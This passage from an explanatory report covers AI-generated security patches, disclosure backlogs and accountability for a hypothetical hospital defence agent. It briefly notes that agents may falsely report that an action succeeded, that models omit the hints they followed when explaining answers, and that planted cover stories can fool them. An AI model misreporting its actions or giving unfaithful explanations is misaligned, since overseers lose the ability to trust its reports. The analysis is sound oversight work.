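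Then someone who knows the code reads the patch. Zhang and colleagues spent about one person-week manually checking patches for each of the two basic agents. At $100 an hour, that is $4,000 per agent, while the models cost $120 for one agent and $222 for the other. Generating patches cheaply therefore does little to reduce the total cost unless the earlier steps remove most of the bad ones.

An AI model can help human reviewers by first choosing among candidate patches. Team Atlanta had an agent choose among patches that several other agents had written for the same flaw, and it usually did better than any single agent. Three candidates were enough, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the choice. Comparing patches side by side helps because a clean repair tends to stand out from one that only suppresses the crash. But if all three patches are wrong, the agent can only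 choose a wrong one, so a person still has to review its choice.

The last step is a staged release, with a quick way back to the old version, because some faults appear only under real use.

### Which checks the more accurate systems used

No human reviewed the finalists' patches during the round, so the systems' accuracy depended on the automatic steps. The table lists the patches that counted towards each system's accuracy.

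| System | Patches counted | Correct | PoVs replayed before submission | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per flaw | Five minutes of fuzzing; a model judged every patch |
| Atlantis | 37 | 84% | All available | A model judged whether the patch addressed the cause |
| Buttercup | 24 | 79% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | An agent reviewed failed attempts |
| BugBuster | 4 | 75% | All available | Skipped the project's tests |
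| Lacrosse | 3 | 33% | One | No further check of the patch; several models voted on which suspected flaws were real |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 32% | All available | Limits on unproven patches |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23% | Up to five | Brief fuzzing and a model's judgement, for unproven patches only |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more accurate systems each used at least one of three checks: testing against several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch, or having a model review the result. That is plausible, but seven systems are too few to separate the effect of each check. RoboDuck replayed every PoV it had and still submitted twice as many bad patches as good ones, so a system also needs to limit which patches it submits. All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were correct, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24 per cent.

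### From a private report to a public fix

Someone who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually reports it privately and keeps the details secret until a fix is out or 90 days have passed, as the AIxCC organisers did. The maintainer confirms the flaw, writes or accepts a fix, and releases it with a public notice, often under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. The secrecy gives maintainers time to fix the flaw, and the deadline stops them from ignoring the report indefinitely.

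Publishing a patch also lets attackers study it to find the flaw it repairs, which they can then try to exploit before organisations install the patch. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, which leaves organisations less time to install the patch.

The real flaws found in the AIxCC final went through this process slowly and with a lot of human help. Woeste describes how Ada Logics, a security company, reproduced all 27 candidate flaws over several rounds of testing before reporting them, so that maintainers would receive only proven bugs. In several cases it sent the system's own patch with the report. One flaw turned out to be a bug that OSS-Fuzz had already found but the project had not yet fixed. Woeste suggests that future systems should compare their findings with a project's documentation before anyone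 reports them.

Kim and colleagues later found that, for one previously unknown flaw in PDFBox, Atlantis had written exactly the same patch that the maintainer adopted. Such a match is about the best evidence that a patch is correct, but it comes too late to help a reviewer. Disclosure began soon after the final in August 2025 and was still under way when Zhang and colleagues wrote their analysis in 2026. The systems took 45 minutes on average to write a patch, so nearly all the delay came afterwards.

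The 90-day norm depends on reports arriving at a pace people can handle. In May 2026, serious flaws reported by Anthropic took about two weeks to fix on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. At that rate, a maintainer fixing them one at a time would finish about six in 90 days. If 45 genuine reports arrive together, the finder must either extend the deadline for most of them or publish unfixed flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

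Slowing down is also risky, because others can find the same flaws while a report waits, and some of them will be attackers. Garrity (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, by September, maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The sensible compromise is to verify the most serious findings first and send them at a rate the project has agreed to.

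### The queue in front of maintainers

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much faster security flaws are being found than fixed. Since April 2026 the project has given partners access to the company's Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic itself reports some of the findings to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports how Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck sorted the ledger's entries as of 2 November.

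| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Most of the 37,966 candidate flaws Anthropic had found were not yet in the ledger. Between early September and early November, the ledger grew by 4,613 entries but gained only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

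The ledger probably understates the repairs. In September, it showed 202 patched flaws while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and found only part of it justified. For instance, the ledger never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. But even if maintainers had fixed twice as many flaws as the ledger shows, about ten would remain unfixed for every one fixed.

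Human review is the bottleneck both for those who report vulnerabilities and for the maintainers who receive the reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. The company has since offered projects free scans whose results the maintainers sort themselves. Poireault adds that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, which leaves those maintainers to do the checking.

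curl's experience suggests how much work it takes to assess reported vulnerabilities. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that VulnCheck covers, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. If each of the 25 finished assessments took an hour, the project spent about four hours for each minor vulnerability it confirmed.

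Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of its reviewed findings are true positives, which is hard to reconcile with curl's results. The discrepancy may arise partly because a finding can describe a real mistake in the code but be useless to the maintainer, either because someone has already reported it or because no attacker can reach it. Curl is also only one project, and an unusually well-examined one. The severity ratings are a clearer problem. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity. With so many findings rated high or critical, maintainers cannot use Claude's ratings to decide which to address first.

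Sending a tested patch with each report saves the maintainer some work. OpenAI says that in Patch the Planet, its joint effort with Trail of Bits, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them and then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 proposed changes by June, of which projects had merged 37. Some of these added tests or tools and repaired no flaw, so the two programmes' totals are not directly comparable. Mierczuk and colleagues use two patches from this initiative as a case study in the limits of AI repair, which suggests that expert involvement does not guarantee a good patch.

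The FuzzingBrain team reports finding 62 flaws after the competition, of which projects have patched 36. Some findings remain unpatched here too, but the patched share is far larger than in Anthropic's ledger. The difference may owe more to follow-up than to the quality of the system, because a team with 62 findings can pursue each one in person.

### Bringing competition systems into ordinary projects

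Maintainers could also run such systems themselves, at a time and pace that suit them. This was difficult for months after AIxCC, even though the code was public. According to Georgia Tech (2026), the systems depended on incompatible infrastructure and nobody had committed to maintaining them.

Team Atlanta is trying to solve both problems with OSS-CRS, a common framework for cyber reasoning systems. It lets a project run one of these systems without rebuilding the competition's cloud set-up, or combine parts of several. The team has moved Atlantis into the framework and made the system work on a laptop with an adjustable budget. It has also added the patching agents from its 2026 test and the selector that chooses among their patches. The Open Source Security Foundation has accepted OSS-CRS as a sandbox project, its category for early-stage work, which brings mentoring and contact with maintainers.

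A system running on a laptop will search less code than the competition's cloud clusters did. That may be an advantage for a small project, because one volunteer can keep up with a system that finds three flaws a month. Patches still need review under the framework, and a project that adopts it should set a limit on open patches before the first scan.

### The patch wave

Every fix a maintainer releases creates work for the organisations that use the software. The UK NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) warns that AI lets skilled people exploit the flaws left by decades of putting off maintenance. Computer Weekly reports that its author, the agency's chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse, expects a "forced correction" across all types of software. There were signs of this by May, when Anthropic noted that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks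 contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

The NCSC advises organisations to start with internet-facing systems and then move inwards, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. It also advises them to update by default, switch on automatic updates, and replace or shield old equipment that can no longer receive patches. Earlier NCSC guidance, reported by The Stack, suggested installing routine updates within five days on internet-facing services and within a week for operating systems and applications. It also advised testing updates and considering a phased rollout, which five days usually leave time for.

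This advice supports automatic deployment, which installs updates that a supplier has reviewed and released, but not automatic merging, which adds an agent's patch to the source code without anyone reading it. If a project merges automatically and its users install automatically, a wrong patch can reach thousands of machines before anyone has looked at it. At least one of the two steps needs a human decision, preferably merging, because one careful reading there protects every user.

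### When to release without waiting for a reader

The argument for automatic merging is that a known flaw stays open while a patch waits for review. How strong that argument is depends on who knows about the flaw. Let w be the probability that the patch is wrong and H the harm from releasing a wrong one. Let E be the expected damage per day while the flaw is open, and t the number of days a review takes. Assume that a wrong patch leaves the flaw open and that the reviewer would have caught it. Releasing at once is then better when

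(1 − w) × E × t > w × H.

In this example, w is 20 per cent, the error rate of the best combination in Team Atlanta's test, and a review takes three days. If only the finder knows about the flaw, E might be $100 a day. Immediate release then makes sense only if a wrong patch would do less than $1,200 of harm, and in almost any service with customers it would do more. If attackers are already using the flaw, E might be $50,000 a day, and the limit rises to $600,000.

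Suppose a bad patch to a payment service would cost $100,000. During an active attack, the formula gives a limit of $600,000 for a simple fix, so the company should release it immediately. For a flaw as complicated as those in 1Password's study, where about three-quarters of patches were wrong in some way, the limit falls to about $53,000 and waiting is better. If an on-call engineer can review the patch within an hour, the limit for the simple fix falls to about $8,000, so the company should wait for the engineer in both cases. As with containment, paying for a fast reviewer is often better than removing the reviewer.

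There is usually a third option, which is to switch off the vulnerable feature or block the traffic that reaches it. This lowers E while someone reads the patch and is much easier to reverse than a code change, but it leaves the flaw in place.

The type of change affects both w and H, so a project can set different rules for each.

| Change | Typical mistake | Sensible authority |
|---|---|---|
| New test or fuzzing harness | It tests the wrong thing | Merge automatically, if it runs on an isolated machine |
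| Update that a supplier has released | It conflicts with other software | Install automatically, in stages |
| Temporary block or disabled feature during an attack | Users lose a function they need | Automatic, with an expiry time and an alert to staff |
| Missing check in a single function | An early exit skips later work | The agent prepares it; one maintainer approves |
| Change to a parser, file format or shared function | The program rejects valid input or breaks other code | Behaviour comparison, then approval by someone who knows that code |
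| Change to logins, permissions or encryption | It opens a new way in | Two people approve |

The fourth row is the most tempting to automate, but doing so would save little time because a maintainer can read a three-line patch in a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues found that basic agents handled textbook repairs well, such as checking the length of an input or tightening the settings of an XML reader, but some patches for these bugs were still wrong. One XML repair left out a critical setting, and several of Team Atlanta's agents added the right check but then made the function exit too early.

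Anthropic, which made one of the two models in 1Password's study, gave the company similar advice. It recommended running patches to verify them, because inspection alone is too weak. It also recommended keeping experts in the relevant code as final reviewers while models remain at their current level.

A company that cannot wait for a volunteer maintainer can also patch its own copy of the software, which open-source licences generally allow. If the patch is wrong, only the company's own service is at risk. After the patch has run under real traffic for some weeks, the company can offer it to the maintainer with the PoV and the results of the comparison. The company has to reapply its change to every new version until the project accepts a fix, so it should do this only for serious flaws that an attacker can reach.

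## Recording actions and deciding who answers for them

Suppose an AI agent protects a hospital's network. One night it mistakes a backup job for ransomware, because both rewrite thousands of files in minutes, and isolates the server that runs the prescribing system. Staff work on paper for three hours, and a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergy record prescribes a drug that makes the patient seriously ill. The family wants to know who decided to isolate the server, but no one on the night shift made that decision.

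### Settling the roles first

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC expects an organisation to decide, before it deploys an agent, who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. According to the agency's text in New Business, people remain accountable for the decision to deploy the agent, its access and safeguards, and the consequences.

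At the hospital, the owner might be the chief information officer, who decides whether the agent runs at all. The head of security can draw up the list of machines it may isolate, but a clinician who knows how losing the prescribing system affects a ward should also approve it. The person who can stop the agent must be on duty at 02:14 and able to act without the owner's permission. The reviewer should be someone who did not set the limits, since people tend to defend rules they approved.

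The names also need updating. If the head of security leaves, the successor should reapprove or change the limits. Otherwise the agent works within limits that nobody still employed there has agreed to.

### What the record of one action contains

CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends logging an agent's activity and making each action traceable to a particular system or user. Tracing an action this way identifies the account that cut off the server, but not the reason. Yazdinejad and colleagues want a record that links the event, the inputs, the assessment and the action, along with the model and policy versions. The table shows what such a record could look like for the hospital.

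| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | 02:14:07, a detector reports rapid rewriting of files on server PX-2 |
| Inputs | The alert, 40 log lines and the inventory entry "PX-2: general server", exactly as the model received them |
| Versions | Model, prompt and policy, with a stored copy of the prompt and the policy |
| Assessment and proposed action | Ransomware, confidence 0.93; isolate PX-2 |
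| Rule that allowed it | Rule 12: the agent may isolate a general server when two detectors agree; approved by the head of security on 3 June |
| Result | The firewall confirms isolation at 02:14:09; 212 users lose their connection |
| Human response | The system pages the on-call engineer at 02:14; the engineer opens the message at 02:51 |
| Reversal | The engineer reconnects PX-2 at 05:20; pharmacists finish entering the paper prescriptions at 09:00 |

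The record already narrows down who could be responsible. The agent misread the backup, but Rule 12 allowed it to act only because the inventory listed the prescribing server as a general one. The recorded result of the isolation must come from the firewall, because an agent can report that an isolation succeeded when it failed.

Yazdinejad and colleagues also call for cryptographic protection. In one common method, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The hospital should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside, or an administrator could rewrite the whole chain undetected. This method protects entries after the system writes them, but doesn't ensure that they were accurate when written.

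The agent's decisions to do nothing need records too. If it had closed a real ransomware alert as harmless, investigators would have only the closed alert to examine. Keeping every input is expensive, and the hospital's logs may contain patient data, so the hospital has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

Yazdinejad and colleagues would judge a record by whether an outsider can use it to reconstruct and verify what happened. Before going live, a hospital can test this by giving an auditor the record of a trial isolation. If the auditor has to ask the supplier what the rule meant, the record is incomplete.

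### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

If an investigator asks a language model agent why it isolated the server, its answer may be fluent but may not describe what produced the action, because the model generates the answer like any other text. In experiments, researchers put hints into test questions and found that models often followed a hint but didn't mention it when explaining their answers.

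An attacker can also shape the model's explanation. A model fooled by a planted cover story, as in Canale's tests, would probably repeat that story as its reason. The explanation can still be a useful lead, for example if it mentions the backup job, but the investigator has to check it against the model's inputs.

A better check is to run the same model version on the stored inputs, perhaps twenty times, then repeat the runs with one input left out at a time. If the model proposes isolation in 19 of 20 runs with the second detector's alert and in 2 of 20 without it, that alert clearly mattered. The developer may have withdrawn the old model, so the hospital should try to secure access to it in the contract. Even with access, the reruns show only which inputs tend to affect the model's output, because that output varies from run to run.

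### Moving accountability to the people who set the limits

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that most rules on cyber security and AI assume that a person watches an incident, weighs the options and authorises a response. In their substation example, approval would take far longer than the time available for defence, a mismatch they call the "governance latency gap". A regulator who later asks who isolated the substation may find that no person did. The discretion lay in the system's design and configuration, so accountability should move to the people who designed it and approved its limits.

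The operator would have to document an "autonomy envelope", essentially a written authority limit that also covers what the system does when something fails. The paper would treat an incomplete or unauditable envelope as a governance failure in itself. The hospital's inquiry would therefore focus on the head of security's approval of Rule 12 on 3 June rather than on what happened at 02:14.

That is mostly right, but the paper exaggerates how badly existing law works when nobody makes a decision at the moment of harm. Courts have long dealt with falling lifts and failing brakes by looking at earlier decisions about design and maintenance. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security, which covers hospitals, already requires an organisation's management to approve its security measures and lets countries hold managers liable for breaches. The G7, OECD and UN frameworks that the paper compares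 are much less specific.

A more serious objection is that designers cannot foresee every case. Rule 12's writers could not have predicted how the model would classify that particular backup job. But they could have predicted that the agent would sometimes raise false alarms, and they could have limited the damage by making reconnection automatic or keeping clinical systems off the list. It is fair to hold designers responsible for those precautions, but not for every wrong action. If they were responsible for every wrong action, their safest course would be to forbid the agent to do anything useful.

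Operators may also take the blame for limits they could not inspect. If hospital staff typed "general server" into the inventory, the mistake is theirs. But if the supplier's software assigned the label automatically and the hospital could not see how, the head of security approved a rule without being able to know which machines it covered. Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that designers, operators, vendors and owners share responsibility, but they don't explain how to divide it. A workable principle is that each party answers for what it could inspect and change. A supplier that keeps part of a limit secret should therefore bear the risk of that part.

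Shifting responsibility to the system's design should not excuse everyone on duty either. The engineer took 37 minutes to open the message, and the hospital should find out whether the engineer was careless or was covering three sites alone.

### The lawsuits after the CrowdStrike outage

No court has yet ruled on a case like the hospital's. The nearest precedent is the litigation over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, in which automatic software also caused damage that nobody intended. The table draws mainly on *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's annual report, and on the company's later report for the quarter to 30 April 2026.

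| Who sued whom | Main complaint | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike | Gross negligence and computer trespass, among others | The two sides were still exchanging evidence in the spring 2026 report |
| Air passengers sued CrowdStrike | Negligence and public nuisance | A judge dismissed the case in June 2025; an appeal court agreed in May 2026; the passengers asked for a rehearing in June |
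| Investors sued CrowdStrike | Misleading statements | A judge dismissed the case in January 2026, and that judgment is final |
| Shareholders sued CrowdStrike's directors and officers on its behalf | Breach of duty | Courts dismissed the remaining cases in March and April 2026 |
| Delta's customers sued Delta | Disrupted travel | A judge revived some of their claims in January 2026 |

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike matters most for AI agents. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its direct losses at more than $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let the gross negligence claim go ahead. The claim concerns decisions CrowdStrike made before the crash. Delta alleges that the company released the file without even minimal testing or a staged rollout. The judge pointed to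 Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error, as The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports. In effect, the claim seeks to hold CrowdStrike accountable for design under existing law.

The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. If Delta wins, a supplier whose agent ignores a customer's settings could face the same claim. But the ruling means only that Delta's allegations, if true, would be enough for a case, and no court has decided whether they are true.

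Even if Delta wins, it may recover little. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions", and even $9 million would be less than 2 per cent of Delta's claimed loss. NBC Philadelphia reports that CrowdStrike also invokes Georgia's economic loss rule, under which a customer who has lost only money generally must sue for breach of contract, where the cap applies, rather than negligence. CRN reports that Ellerbe found Delta's general arguments against the rule unpersuasive, even though the two claims survived. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help.

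The passengers wanted compensation for costs such as new flights and Uber rides, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025). They also allege stress and physical injuries, Chiem (2026) reports in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*. They lost because of a law specific to aviation. The judge ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airlines' prices and services, overrode their claims even though CrowdStrike is only a supplier, Computer Weekly reports. If such claims were allowed, suppliers would probably charge airlines more to cover the risk, according to the reasoning quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit gave no reasons for its decision in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026).

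Delta, which ran the software, faced claims of its own, as Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, although the US government has closed its investigation of the airline, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Insurance is also uncertain, as United Airlines' cyber insurer refuses to cover the airline's outage losses, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

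CrowdStrike's two reports show net expenses from the outage totalling about $196 million by the end of April 2026, less than two-fifths of what Delta alone claims to have lost.

### Who might pay for the hospital's mistake

In the United States, the patient would probably sue the hospital first. The hospital owes its patients reasonable care whatever software it uses, and it cannot pass the blame to the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers. The patient's lawyers would ask why the agent could isolate a clinical server and why the paper procedure gave the doctor no access to allergy records. US health-privacy rules require hospitals to plan for working without their electronic records, so a regulator could also ask about the paper procedure.

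The hospital would then turn to the security supplier. If it settled with the patient for $2 million and its contract capped the supplier's liability at a year's fees, $300,000, the hospital would bear at least $1.7 million unless it could get around the cap. It might do so by proving gross negligence, for example, which many American states do not let a contract excuse. A supplier's warranty may not help either. CrowdStrike describes one that covers certain costs of a security breach for some customers, but the hospital had only a false alarm. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate clause on damage caused by the defence itself.

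The patient can also sue the supplier directly and would have a better chance than the air passengers did. The Airline Deregulation Act does not apply to hospitals, the economic loss rule generally does not cover physical injury, and the patient never signed the contract with the cap. The patient would still have to prove that the supplier was careless, perhaps by showing that it never tested the agent against ordinary backup jobs.

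The model developer is the hardest party to hold liable. It usually has a contract with the supplier, not the hospital, and that contract normally limits its liability. It can also argue that the supplier chose a general-purpose model, knowing that such models make mistakes, and gave it the power to isolate servers. The case against the developer would be stronger if it had advertised the model for unattended containment or changed the model without notice.

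A new EU directive on product liability will soon make it easier for European patients to claim compensation. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include the model's developer. If a company withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a supplier takes a legal risk by withholding its logs. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

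### What the hospital has to report

Under NIS2, an incident is any event that compromises the availability of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. A European hospital that lost its prescribing system for three hours would probably have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. EU data-protection law may require a separate report within 72 hours, because losing access to patient data can count as a data breach.

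An American hospital might not have to report the same outage as a cyber incident. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 sets a 72-hour deadline and leaves the details to CISA's regulations, but it concerns events that endanger systems or data "without lawful authority". The hospital had authorised its agent to isolate servers, so the mistake probably falls outside the definition. The federal duty to report breaches of health data covers improper access, use and disclosure, none of which occurs when a server is merely unreachable. State patient-safety rules may still require the hospital to report the patient's injury.

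None of these cyber-incident rules expressly requires the hospital to disclose that an AI took the action. The final report under NIS2 must give the likely root cause, and the hospital could hardly do that honestly without mentioning the agent. But it could write "automated security software isolated a server" and leave out that the decision came from a language model.

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, though most cyber-defence agents are probably not high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, to the EU's AI Office. Such a report would show the model's part in the incident, but developers may never learn that a patient was harmed unless the supplier tells them, so the contracts should require suppliers to do so.

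The hospital should disclose the agent's role even where no rule requires it, and name the model version and the backup software. Other hospitals may run the same combination and could have the same problem when their next backups start, perhaps at two the next morning.
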